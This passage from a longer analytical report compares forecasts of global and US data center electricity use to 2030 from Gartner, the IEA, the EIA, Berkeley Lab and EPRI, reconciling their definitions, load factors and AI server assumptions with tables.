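The Base Case's regional figures also barely changed. In 2025 the IEA projected that consumption would rise from 2024 to 2030 by around 240 TWh in the United States, 175 TWh in China and a little over 45 TWh in Europe. The 2026 tables give increases of 243, 175 and 46 TWh. The agency probably checked the old projection against a year of evidence and saw no reason to change it, rather than rebuilding it from new data. Growth in 2025 had matched its expectations.

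Investment and project pipelines grew much faster than expected, but the IEA's outlook held steady. In slides from June 2026, the agency says bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology offset that growth. Because of these bottlenecks, which include a shortage of the memory that AI chips need, the IEA considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did before.

That judgment explains the cut to the Lift-Off Case. Three times the 2024 level would be about 1,250 TWh, so the IEA's range now excludes a result close to the one Gartner expects. Since the 2035 figure fell much less, the IEA seems to have moved the growth later rather than dropped it. In the new Lift-Off Case, data center electricity use grows by about 105 TWh a year up to 2030 and 126 TWh a year after that.

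The Headwinds Case rose just as much but got less attention. In the old version, consumption leveled off after 2030 at around 700 TWh. In the new one, it reaches 833 TWh in 2030 and keeps growing. The projection probably rose because operators have since built or ordered a lot of equipment that they will use even if enthusiasm for AI fades.

The width of the range for 2030 shrank from roughly 550 TWh to 175 TWh in a single year as both ends moved inward. Some narrowing makes sense because 2030 is closer and more of the construction is under way, but a two-thirds reduction means the range either was too wide before or is too narrow now. What the IEA published in November suggests that it is now too narrow.

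### The November 2026 update

The IEA published its main annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, on November 19. In the report's Stated Policies Scenario, data centers could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The scenario's figure is comparable to the Base Case figure, despite the different names, because the IEA builds its data center projections into the *Outlook*'s scenarios.

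An increase from 945 to 1,000 TWh would be about 6%, though the true change could be smaller because 1,000 is a round number. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a secondhand account on a minor news site, reports that the *Outlook* projects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI-optimized servers. As a rough check, if the 120 GW is added to the 114 GW installed in 2025, the total in 2030 would be 234 GW, compared with 226 GW in the April report. At the April load factor, that capacity would use about 980 TWh.

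Whether the exact figure is 980 or 1,000 TWh, the IEA's central projection is now close to the 1,008 TWh in the Lift-Off Case, its optimistic scenario for AI growth from seven months earlier, in April. The revision narrows the gap with Gartner from about 250 TWh to about 200 TWh.

The *Outlook* puts more weight on very large AI sites. The IEA used satellite images to track construction at 93 of them and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In April, the IEA reported that the capacity of such sites had more than tripled in 18 months, so either construction has sped up or the agency is now tracking a different set of sites.

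Fewer than 100 of these projects would need about 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak electricity demand. If they were all finished and fully equipped by 2030, they would account for over 40% of the 120 GW of new capacity. That may well not happen, since sites this large open in stages and the 50 GW may be their eventual maximum.

The *Outlook*'s investment figures suggest that the IEA still expects the boom to slow. 金融界 reports that data center investment was $565 billion in 2025 and will total about $4 trillion by 2030. Spread over 2026 to 2030, that is $800 billion a year. According to the IEA's April figures, the largest technology companies alone were on course to spend over $700 billion in 2026, although not all of that goes to data centers. If the $4 trillion is right, annual investment can't grow much beyond its 2026 level for the rest of the decade.

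## Where do Gartner and the IEA agree, and where do they part?

Gartner and the IEA largely agree on how much electricity data centers use today, how fast that use grew in 2025 and how heavily operators use their equipment. They disagree about how much equipment operators will install by 2030. The disagreement is mostly about AI servers, and the gap between the two totals probably understates it.

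### The figures on a common footing

Both organizations publish a figure in gigawatts next to the one in terawatt-hours, and together the two imply a load factor. For Gartner in 2025, the average load and then the load factor are:

447 TWh ÷ 8.76 = 51 GW

51 GW ÷ 104 GW = 49%

The same steps work for the other years and for the IEA:

| | Electricity use (TWh) | Published power figure (GW) | Average load (GW) | Implied load factor |
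|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | 447 | 104 | 51 | 49% |
| IEA, 2025 | 485 | 114 | 55 | 49% |
| Gartner, 2026 | 565 | 132 | 64 | 49% |
| Gartner, 2030 | over 1,200 | 290 | over 137 | at least 47% |
| IEA Base Case, 2030 | 945 | 226 | 108 | 48% |
| IEA Lift-Off Case, 2030 | 1,008 | 241 | 115 | 48% |
| IEA November update, 2030 | about 1,000 | about 234 | about 114 | about 49% |

(The IEA's own tables give 48% for 2025, and the difference comes from rounding. The 234 GW in the last row is the estimate made earlier from press reports of the *World Energy Outlook*.)

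The close match suggests that Gartner's "power demand" is roughly the same as the IEA's installed capacity for whole facilities. This is an inference, but the alternatives fit less well. At the IEA's average PUE of 1.38, IT equipment would use about 324 of the 447 TWh, an average load of 37 GW. If the 104 GW covered only IT equipment, the load factor would therefore be 36%, whereas the IEA's tables imply 49%. Reserved grid capacity also fits poorly, because operators tend to reserve more than they install. That should put Gartner's load factor well below the IEA's, but the two are close.

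The match is weak evidence for a load factor of about 48%. The IEA borrows US estimates of how heavily servers are used, and Gartner may have done the same, or may calculate one of its two series from the other. If AI servers raised the world average to 55%, Gartner's 290 GW would use about 1,400 TWh, and both organizations' estimates would be too low.

The load factor also doesn't show whether Gartner's 2030 figure includes demand that the grid can't meet. If Gartner left power shortages out of both the gigawatts and the terawatt-hours, the ratio between them would look the same.

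### Close agreement about 2025

The IEA's estimate for 2025 is 38 TWh, or 8.5%, higher than Gartner's. That difference is within the uncertainty of about ±10% that Kamiya and Coroamă found for 2023, so it gives little reason to prefer either estimate. Their growth estimates for 2025 are also similar, at 15.5% for Gartner and 17% for the IEA.

They may be closer still on servers. Gartner's two server rows add up to 288 TWh. The IEA puts servers at around 60% of data center electricity, which would be about 290 TWh in 2025. Most of the 38 TWh would then lie in everything else, for which Gartner has 159 TWh and the IEA about 195 TWh. (The 60% is a round number, and each percentage point is worth 5 TWh.)

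Total data center electricity is 1.55 times server electricity in Gartner's forecast and about 1.67 times in the IEA's. Gartner's ratio should not be compared with the IEA's average PUE of 1.38, which would wrongly suggest that Gartner assumes much less efficient buildings, because PUE is total electricity divided by the electricity used by all IT equipment, not just servers.

The 1.55 could be a true PUE only if Gartner counted storage and networks with the servers. It would then be higher than the 1.49 that the IEA estimates for colocation sites, even though efficient hyperscale sites use two-fifths of the world total. If Gartner instead put storage and networks in its infrastructure row, and they use about a tenth of the electricity, all IT equipment uses roughly 333 TWh and the PUE is 1.34. That is close to the IEA's figure, so the apparent difference in efficiency probably comes from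 how Gartner categorizes the equipment.

The regional figures seem to agree less well, judging by what Gartner has published. Its November 2025 statement that the United States and China account for over two-thirds of the total fits the IEA's figures of 70% in 2025 and 74% in 2030. But the split between the two countries seems to differ. Tom's Hardware reports 204 TWh for the United States in 2026, without giving a source, while the IEA's figure for 2025 is already 224 TWh. If the 204 TWh is Gartner's number, Gartner puts a smaller share of the total in the United States and a larger share elsewhere than the IEA does, and their agreement on the world total comes partly from errors or differences in definition that cancel out.

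### The lines cross in 2026 or 2027

Gartner's forecast starts below the IEA's and ends above it. The table shows both forecasts in terawatt-hours. Gartner published its numbers for 2025 to 2027, and both organizations published theirs for 2030. The numbers marked "~" are interpolated, assuming a constant growth rate.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 447 | 565 | 702 | ~840 | ~1,000 | over 1,200 |
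| IEA Base Case, April | 485 | ~555 | ~635 | ~725 | ~825 | 945 |
| IEA November update | 485 | ~560 | ~650 | ~750 | ~865 | about 1,000 |
| Gartner minus April Base Case | −38 | ~10 | ~67 | ~115 | ~175 | at least 255 |

On these assumptions, Gartner's and the IEA's projections of electricity use cross in 2026. Their capacity projections cross at about the same time. Gartner forecasts 132 GW for 2026, and constant growth would bring the IEA's Base Case to about 131 GW that year.

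The year in which Gartner's forecast passes the IEA's Base Case depends on how the Base Case grows. If it grew by the same 92 TWh every year instead of by the same percentage, it would reach 577 TWh in 2026 and 669 TWh in 2027. Gartner's forecast would then be slightly below it in 2026 and above it in 2027.

This makes the 2026 total a poor test of which forecast is right, since an estimate of around 560 TWh would be consistent with both. Growth is a better test because Gartner expects 26% in 2026, while the interpolated Base Case grows by 14% to 19%, each from its own 2025 estimate. If a third analyst used the same method for both years and found 25% growth, that would support Gartner even if the analyst's total were much lower than 565 TWh. The totals should be further apart by 2027, at 702 TWh for Gartner and 635 to 670 TWh for the April Base Case.

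### What accounts for the gap in 2030

Gartner's figure for 2030 is at least 255 TWh, or 27%, above the IEA's April Base Case. The difference in capacity accounts for the whole gap. Gartner's 290 GW is 28% more than the IEA's 226 GW, and at the IEA's load factor the extra 64 GW would use about 268 TWh. Gartner's slightly lower load factor reduces the gap by about 13 TWh.

Gartner and the IEA disagree about growth more than the gap suggests, because Gartner starts from a lower 2025 estimate. At the IEA's growth rate of 14% a year, Gartner's estimate would rise to about 870 TWh, 74 TWh less than the IEA's forecast. Gartner's own rate of 22% adds about 330 TWh to that. Gartner expects operators to add 186 GW in five years, while the IEA expects 112 GW.

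In the interpolated paths, about three-quarters of the 255 TWh difference appears after 2027. Gartner expects capacity to grow by 28 GW in 2026, not far above the Base Case's average of 22 GW a year, but then by nearly 40 GW a year from 2027 to 2030.

Gartner's release uses the word "over", so the actual forecast could also be higher than the stated figure. If the load factor stayed at 49%, as in Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026, 290 GW would use about 1,245 TWh, and the gap would be 300 TWh.

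Gartner's forecast is well outside the IEA's April range. It exceeds the Lift-Off Case by at least 192 TWh and 49 GW, both about a fifth. In the IEA's longer projections, the Lift-Off Case would first pass 1,200 TWh in 2032, and the Base Case has only 1,193 TWh and 277 GW in 2035. Measured against the Base Case, then, Gartner expects the same growth to arrive five years sooner. (The comparison is loose, because the 2035 numbers are exploratory.)

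The November update narrows the gap, but the sources of the gap are the same. Gartner's electricity forecast is at least 20% higher than the IEA's new projection of roughly 1,000 TWh, and its capacity forecast is about 24% higher. Gartner's growth rate is 22% a year, compared with about 16% for the IEA if the IEA hasn't changed its 2025 estimate of 485 TWh. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the new projection is double the current level. This could mean that the IEA now starts from 500 TWh, which would make its growth rate 15% a year, or simply that someone rounded 485.

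Before Gartner raised its forecast in June, its figure for 2030 was 980 TWh, only 35 TWh above the IEA's 945 TWh. Neither organization has obviously changed what it counts since then, so a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain why the gap has grown.

There is a more general reason to doubt that definitions explain the 2030 gap. If Gartner counted sites that the IEA leaves out, such as cryptocurrency mines, their electricity should already appear in 2025, when Gartner's total is the lower of the two. Those sites would have to grow enormously to matter by 2030. A narrower definition at Gartner fits the 2025 figures better. The 38 TWh difference that year is a third of the IEA's estimate for enterprise data centers, so Gartner might be missing some of the small server rooms in office buildings, for example. In that case, counting the same sites would widen the 2030 gap.

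### AI servers and AI data centers

Definitions matter much more for the AI figures. For 2025, Gartner puts the electricity use of AI-optimized servers at 95 TWh, excluding cooling, while the IEA's figures imply about 155 TWh for AI-focused data centers, including cooling. Comparing the two directly would misleadingly suggest that the IEA's estimate of electricity use for AI is over 60% higher.

Adding a proportional share of infrastructure raises Gartner's figure to about 147 TWh, which removes most of the difference. The close match is partly luck, because AI-focused data centers also contain conventional servers and some accelerated servers run in ordinary data centers. AI servers may also need less than a proportional share of cooling, since many are in new, efficient buildings. At the IEA's hyperscale PUE of 1.13, with no allowance for storage or networks, Gartner's 95 TWh would rise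 to only 107 TWh.

In slides from June 2026, the IEA calls these facilities "AI-optimised" data centers, which is easy to confuse with Gartner's nearly identical label for servers. The slides also give slightly different growth rates, with electricity use from 2025 to 2030 tripling in AI data centers and rising 40% in conventional ones. Those rates fit the Base Case totals only if AI data centers used about 165 TWh in 2025, so the 155 TWh above could be off by 10 TWh.

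For 2030, the mismatch has the opposite effect and makes the two forecasts look closer than they are. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers will use 465 TWh, or 49% of its total, while AI-optimized servers would use an estimated 47% of Gartner's. The IEA's figure covers whole data centers, but Gartner's covers only the servers. If a proportional share of infrastructure is included, AI would use about 870 TWh in Gartner's forecast, or 72% of the total.

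### Which machines make up the difference

Comparing servers with servers is fairer. Gartner's figures in the table below and the IEA's 320 TWh for accelerated servers come from the earlier estimates for 2030.

Conventional servers' electricity use in the IEA's projection is harder to estimate, so the table gives a range from two calculations. Both use the IEA's projected growth of 9% a year for these servers. If they also account for 20% of the growth from 2024 to 2030, as the IEA projected, they use about 260 TWh in 2030. Starting instead from servers' 60% share of the 2024 total, and subtracting about 65 TWh for accelerated servers, gives about 310 TWh.

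| Use in 2030 (TWh, all estimated except the totals) | Gartner | IEA Base Case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or accelerated servers | 565 | 320 | +245 |
| Conventional servers | 215 | 260 to 310 | −45 to −95 |
| Cooling, storage, networks and the rest | 420 | 315 to 365 | +55 to +105 |
| Total | over 1,200 | 945 | at least +255 |

The difference in AI server electricity use is nearly as large as the whole gap between the two totals. The Gartner estimate depends only slightly on the assumptions about the other two rows. Applying the 44% share from Gartner's November 2025 forecast to the new total gives about 530 TWh, still 210 TWh more than the IEA. The IEA's split is less certain because it dates from April 2025, and the agency may have changed the mix since then.

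At a load factor of 48%, it would take about 58 GW of AI servers to use the extra 245 TWh. The IEA expects operators to add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling, with annual AI chip shipments at 2.2 times their 2025 level. Gartner's forecast therefore implies nearly three more years' worth of server installations at that pace. Chip factories would have to produce enough chips for these servers, and power companies would have to supply enough electricity to run them.

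Gartner forecasts higher electricity use than the IEA for AI servers but lower use for conventional ones, so the differences partly cancel in the totals. Combining Gartner's forecast for AI servers with the IEA's for conventional servers gives around 1,300 TWh in 2030. The reverse combination gives about 840 TWh, close to the IEA's Headwinds Case. The two published totals are closer together than these combined figures.

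Gartner's November 2025 forecast already put AI-optimized servers at 432 TWh in 2030, about 110 TWh more than the IEA's implied figure for accelerated servers, even though the two totals differed by only 35 TWh.

Some of the difference in the third row could come from assumptions about efficiency. Gartner's ratio of total to server electricity barely changes, from 1.55 in 2025 to 1.53 in 2027, while the IEA expects the average PUE to fall by over 6% from 2025 to 2030. If Gartner assumes no improvement and the IEA's assumption turns out to be right, Gartner's 2030 total would be up to 80 TWh too high for that reason alone. But the steady ratio might also mean Gartner expects electricity use by storage and networks to grow fast enough to offset better cooling.

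The IEA may have moved toward Gartner on how much of the growth comes from AI. In the April figures, AI-focused data centers account for about two-thirds of the growth in electricity use from 2025 to 2030. According to O'Sullivan's report of the November *Outlook*, AI-optimized servers account for more than three-quarters of new capacity. Part of the change could be another mismatch of categories, because the first share is of electricity used by whole facilities and the second is of capacity in gigawatts. In Gartner's forecast, AI accounts for about 95% of the growth, calculated by the same proportional method as before.

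## What does the EIA project for the United States?

In *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, released on April 8, the EIA projects that U.S. data center servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh a year by 2050. This headline range excludes electricity used by cooling, storage and network equipment. According to the EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), servers used an estimated 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025 and will use 22% to 33% by 2050. (The commercial sector is roughly everything except homes, industry and transportation.) These figures aren't directly comparable with Gartner's 1,200 TWh or the IEA's 945 TWh, which are worldwide projections for whole facilities in 2030.

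The EIA publishes yearly values for each case in spreadsheets, but the text of its reports concentrates on 2050. A rough interpolation gives 140 to 170 TWh for servers in 2030. It starts from about 105 TWh in 2025, or 7% of the roughly 1,500 TWh that the commercial sector used. At a constant percentage growth rate, servers would use 140 TWh in 2030 if they reach 446 TWh in 2050, and 158 TWh if they reach 818 TWh. The top of the range, about 170 TWh, allows for faster early growth in the lower case, with servers reaching 446 TWh by 2040 and then staying there. The interpolation would still miss a burst of growth in the next few years.

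### A baseline that is not a forecast

The 446 TWh comes from the Counterfactual Baseline, which the EIA called the Reference case until this year. The EIA changed the name because readers often mistook the case for the agency's preferred or most likely outcome. The EIA still builds the case the same way and warns that it "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases".

The baseline shows what would happen if the laws and regulations in force in December 2025 stayed in place and technology improved gradually. It's counterfactual because laws will change. For example, it includes federal limits on power plants' carbon emissions, which the government proposed to repeal in June 2025. The baseline is there so that the other cases can be compared with it.

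The 818 TWh comes from the High Electricity Demand case, which changes only the assumptions about data centers. Total US electricity consumption grows by 1.6% a year in that case, compared with 1.5% in a separate case in which the whole economy grows faster. Heavier data center use therefore raises total electricity consumption about as much as faster economic growth does.

The two cases bound the EIA's own projections, but the agency gives no probability that the outcome will fall between them.

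### How the model treats a data center

The EIA calculates server use in the commercial buildings module of its energy model. According to *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), this module sorts buildings into 11 types in nine regions and projects their floor space. It then estimates how much heating, cooling, lighting and other services each square foot needs.

To project server electricity use, the EIA starts with a 2018 survey of commercial buildings, which shows where the data center rooms are. It estimates growth since then from data on server numbers and power draw in a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). Standalone data centers have no building type, so the EIA counts them under "other". In the High Electricity Demand case, their servers use 581 of the 818 TWh that all servers use in 2050, and servers in hospitals, offices and other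 buildings use the remaining 237 TWh.

The EIA has listed servers separately only since the 2026 edition. Previously it counted them under "computing", together with desktop computers, laptops and monitors. The EIA's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* (2025) projects that computing will rise from 8% of commercial electricity in 2024 to 20% in 2050. In the 2026 edition, servers alone reach at least 22%. The older projection made no special allowance for AI.

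The EIA counts the electricity for cooling servers under space cooling, for their fans under ventilation, and for communications equipment and backup power supplies under "other uses". These categories also include shops, schools and every other kind of commercial building, so outsiders can't add up a total for whole data centers.

The EIA assumes that data center floor space needs up to 2.9 times as much energy for cooling as other floor space. In the EIA's High Electricity Demand case, servers use 372 TWh more in 2050 than in the baseline, and space cooling uses 84 TWh more. That is about 0.23 TWh of extra cooling for each extra TWh of server use. This seems high for AI facilities, for which Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate a PUE of about 1.14, or 0.14 TWh of overhead for each TWh of IT use.

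The EIA also assumes that servers draw the same power at every hour of the day, so 818 TWh a year is a constant load of 93 GW. A flat load doesn't imply a load factor of 100%, since a site that always draws half its installed capacity also has a flat load. The assumption matters more for power plants than for the annual total, because a flat load must be supplied on windless nights as well as sunny afternoons.

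### What separates the two cases

The cases differ in how many servers there are, how many of them are built for AI, and how much power those draw:

| In 2050 | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Installed servers | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers' share | 30% | 60% |
| Growth in the number of AI servers after 2040 | linear | exponential |
| Extra efficiency gains after 2040 | 10% less power every three years | none |
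| Electricity used by servers | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |

The EIA also says the average AI server draws 40% more power in the high case. Most of this difference probably comes from the same efficiency assumption. Three cuts of 10% between 2040 and 2050 would leave a server's power draw at 73% of what it would otherwise be, so a server without those cuts would draw 37% more.

The EIA's baseline count of AI servers looks very low compared with Berkeley Lab's latest numbers. Smith and colleagues expect nearly 19 million AI servers in the United States in 2030, almost 40% of all servers. The EIA's baseline has 18 million in 2050, or 30% of 60 million servers.

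The high case is hard to reproduce from its own assumptions. Smith and colleagues' figures put average electricity use in 2030 at about 19 megawatt-hours (MWh) for an AI server and 2.3 MWh for a conventional one. Applying those averages to the baseline's 60 million servers gives about 435 TWh, close to the published 446 TWh. Applying them to the high case, with 40% more power for each AI server, gives about 1,900 TWh, more than twice the published 818 TWh. Servers in 2050 may be very different from those of 2030, but the EIA's totals imply that the average server uses slightly less electricity in the high case than in the baseline, even though the share of AI servers is twice as large and each one draws more power.

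In a table of assumptions in the same document, the EIA lists annual server consumption in 2050 as 800 and 1,440 TWh, about 1.8 times the results of 446 and 818 TWh it publishes elsewhere. It doesn't explain the difference. The larger numbers could include cooling and other equipment, but the table labels them as server consumption. The smaller numbers are safer to quote because the EIA uses them in its main report and its later article.

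### Why the EIA's 2025 figure looks low

The IEA estimates that US data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, including 173 TWh for IT equipment. The EIA's figure of 105 TWh for servers is less than half of the IEA's total and about 60% of its IT equipment figure. Differences in definition explain most of the gap with the total, but they don't fully explain the gap with the IT equipment figure.

Storage and network equipment each use up to about 5% of a data center's electricity, or at most 22 TWh together. Subtracting that from 173 TWh leaves 151 TWh for servers. The IEA's rule of thumb that servers use 60% of the total gives 134 TWh. Berkeley Lab's figures give a similar result. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for whole facilities in 2024 and growth of 22% in 2025, which makes about 234 TWh. At 60% of that, servers would use 140 TWh.

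The EIA's estimate is therefore 30 to 45 TWh lower than the others, even when all the estimates cover only servers. Rounding explains little of this gap, because even an unrounded share of 7.5% of commercial electricity would raise the EIA's figure to only 113 TWh.

The EIA's starting point doesn't seem to be the problem either. The EIA projects that servers will use 8.5 times as much electricity in 2050 as in 2018 in the baseline, and 15.7 times as much in the high case. Dividing the published 2050 figures by those multiples gives about 52 TWh for 2018 in both cases. If anything, that is high for servers alone, since Smith and colleagues report that various analysts put total US data center consumption at roughly 60 to 80 TWh around 2017, and in their own model cooling, power losses and networks took almost 40% of the 2018 total.

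The gap must then come from growth since 2018. In the EIA's numbers, server electricity use doubles by 2025, while the other estimates imply that US data centers' total use has roughly tripled or quadrupled since 2017. Berkeley Lab's count of installed servers also roughly doubled, from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024. The EIA may have given too little weight to the rise in power per server, although it says it used Berkeley Lab's data on both power draw and server counts.

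Part of the difference might come from how servers are classified by sector. The EIA's commercial sector leaves out manufacturing, so a server room in a factory wouldn't count, and a utility could bill a very large data center as an industrial customer. Neither explanation comes with an estimate of its size. Until the EIA publishes a reconciliation, its server figures are better evidence about how different assumptions change the long-term trend than about how much electricity data centers use now.

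### Berkeley Lab expects far more by 2030

In its Reference Case, Berkeley Lab projects that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, while the IEA projects 426 TWh. The difference of 223 TWh is as large as the IEA's estimate of what all US data centers used in 2025.

| TWh | Servers in 2025 | Whole facilities in 2025 | Servers in 2030 | Whole facilities in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, both cases | ~105 | ~160 to 175 | ~140 to 170 | ~210 to 285 |
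| IEA Base Case, April | ~135 to 150 | 224 | ~255 to 285 | 426 |
| Berkeley Lab Reference Case | ~140 | ~234 | ~425 | 649 |

(Numbers marked "~" are estimates. The conversions for the EIA and the IEA assume that servers use 60% to 67% of the total.)

Berkeley Lab projects that servers will use about 425 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as the EIA's baseline projects for 2050, even though the EIA based its growth estimates on an earlier report from the lab. The lab's new report came out in June 2026, two months too late for the current *Outlook*.

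The comparison with the IEA is more informative because the two use much the same method. Their estimates for 2025 differ by only about 4%. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap in 2030 mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips the industry will ship. They had shipment data and forecasts from IDC up to late 2025, whereas the IEA's server series dates from 2024.

Since the laboratory's previous report, IDC had cut its forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecasts of revenue. Buyers are getting fewer, more expensive chips that each draw more power. The laboratory also lowered its historical estimates, with the figure for 2023 falling from 176 TWh to about 168 TWh, closer to the IEA's 154 TWh.

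Smith and colleagues test the Reference Case by changing one assumption at a time:

| Change | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (Reference Case) | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 TWh |
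| All the high assumptions together | 843 TWh |

The largest change concerns inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests. Operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, so many sit idle the rest of the time. The Reference Case assumes that inference servers are 20% utilized in 2030 and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh with the same number of servers.

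Little evidence supports choosing one of those values over another. The 20% for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware designer at a chip company confirmed it. Other industry experts told the laboratory that idle power could be as high as 50% at commercial sites that keep machines ready to respond quickly. If they are right, even 782 TWh would be too low. The utilization figure is based only on expert opinion.

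The Reference Case also has a bias in the other direction, toward overestimating demand. IDC has no separate US figure for custom AI chips, so Smith and colleagues assign all of the world's shipments to the United States, even though Google, for example, rents out some of its chips from data centers in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The case with 15% fewer chips partly allows for this, but still comes to 578 TWh, over a third more than the IEA's projection. Even the laboratory's lowest estimate is 95 TWh above the IEA's.

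### Counting projects instead of servers

In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) start with the data centers operating, under construction or planned in each state, and vary how many of the unfinished ones developers complete. They project that US data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. The range includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.

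That range is about 60% higher than EPRI's projection from two years earlier, mainly because developers have announced and started so many projects. According to EPRI's explanation for general readers, the outcome depends on how many sites get built and how quickly they fill up.

EPRI's range is wide enough to include both the IEA's 426 TWh and Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh. Its low scenario is well above the 210 to 285 TWh that the EIA's figures suggest, which is evidence against a total that low. EPRI's evidence is reasonably independent of Berkeley Lab's, because EPRI uses a list of building sites and Berkeley Lab uses a forecast of chip shipments, and these can be wrong for different reasons. But a boom in AI investment would inflate both.

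EPRI also assumes that operators will use their capacity more heavily. It projects 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity in 2030, compared with 35 to 44 GW in 2024. Average load, including cooling, works out to 46% to 63% of IT capacity in 2024 and 68% to 77% in 2030. If that percentage didn't rise, EPRI's 2030 figures would be between a few percent and two-fifths lower.

The growth would vary widely by state. Virginia is the only state where data centers now use more than 20% of the electricity, and Blanford and colleagues expect that share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030. In their medium scenario, seven more states pass 20%.

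National percentages from different sources also can't be compared directly if they use different totals for US electricity. EPRI puts data centers at 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case has 649 TWh, or 11.8%, which is in the lower half of EPRI's range by percentage but the upper half in terawatt-hours. Berkeley Lab divides by a forecast of about 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, while EPRI's percentages imply a total of 4,200 to 4,650 TWh. On EPRI's totals, 649 TWh would be 14% or 15%.

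### What the US figures mean for the world total

The differences between US forecasts are nearly large enough to account for the gap between the IEA and Gartner. In the IEA's Base Case, data centers outside the United States use 519 TWh in 2030. Adding Berkeley Lab's US figure of 649 TWh gives a world total of 1,168 TWh, close to Gartner's 1,200. Using EPRI's US range instead gives a world total between about 900 and 1,310 TWh.

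This sum is probably too high, because some of the custom chips that Berkeley Lab places in the United States are already counted in the IEA's figures for other countries. Gartner and Berkeley Lab may also still disagree about the United States. Berkeley Lab's growth rates lead to about 300 TWh there in 2026, while the figure in Tom's Hardware, which may be Gartner's, is 204 TWh. But the sum does show that the IEA's kind of model, with newer shipment data, can produce a result near Gartner's.

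### The next two years

The EIA also publishes the *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, a monthly forecast that currently runs to the end of 2027. The agency calls these numbers forecasts and reserves "projections" for the *Annual Energy Outlook*. The monthly report does not forecast data center demand separately. It forecasts electricity sales to homes, businesses and industry, so data centers appear only as part of the growth in those totals.

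Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA's June forecast has US electricity consumption rising from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,271 TWh in 2026 and 4,397 TWh in 2027. A month later, the EIA had changed each forecast by only 2 TWh. The EIA also expects commercial customers to use more electricity than homes in 2026, for the first time on record, according to SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*.

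The EIA forecasts that total US electricity use will grow by about 200 TWh in two years, which provides a check on the data center estimates. In the IEA's Base Case, US data centers would add about 65 TWh over that time at a constant growth rate, or a third of that growth. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, they would add about 140 TWh, or 70%. For 2026 alone, Berkeley Lab's increase of nearly 70 TWh would account for almost all of the 76 TWh that the EIA expects for the whole country. Either electricity use in the rest of the economy is barely growing, or one of the two numbers is off.

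The IEA's forecast of US demand growth is more consistent with its data center figures. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) reports that the IEA expects total US demand to grow by 2% a year to 2030, with data centers responsible for about half. That growth would add about 435 TWh, and half of that is close to the 202 TWh that US data centers add in the Base Case.

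The EIA's monthly forecast uses forecasts from grid operators in the regions where data centers are growing fastest, so it isn't a fully independent check. The EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) names two of these operators: ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and PJM, whose territory includes Virginia. In the February edition of its forecast, the EIA projected that electricity use would grow by an average of 10% a year in ERCOT's area and 3% in PJM's between 2025 and 2027. If those operators count too many developers' connection requests as future demand, the EIA's forecast will also be too high.

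The same analysis also models faster demand growth. It raises growth rates by half in the regions with many data centers and by one percentage point elsewhere, but assumes no additional power plants because there isn't time to build them by 2027. Gas-fired generation then rises by 7.3% in two years instead of 1.7%, and coal-fired generation falls by 5% instead of 9.3%. Most regions meet the extra demand with little change in price. In Texas, which has few connections to neighboring grids, the faster growth raises the average wholesale price in 2027 by 79%.

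Better data on data centers will have to come from the annual survey that the EIA proposed in November. The results would come too late to show how much electricity US data centers used in 2025, but they would give the EIA a much newer starting point than a 2018 building survey.

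## What do other analysts expect by 2030?

Other analysts expect the world's data centers to use from roughly 900 TWh to over 2,200 TWh of electricity in 2030. Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh ranks in the middle, and the IEA's projections rank near the bottom. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much electricity data centers use today. Applying every analyst's growth rate to the IEA's past estimates would narrow the range to about 900 to 1,300 TWh and put Gartner close to the top.

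### The ranking

S&P Global, a financial data company, has the two highest figures. Grama (2025) reported the company's "low-end case" in November 2025, in which electricity use rises from 860 TWh in 2025 to 1,587 TWh in 2030. The company's 2026 trends report, *2026年地平线顶级趋势报告*, has a "high-growth view" of over 2,200 TWh.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in May 2026 that data centers used 500 TWh in 2025. It expects them to use 1,114 TWh, apparently in 2030. JLL, a real estate services company, forecasts capacity instead of electricity use in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, published in January 2026. It expects capacity to reach 200 GW by 2030.

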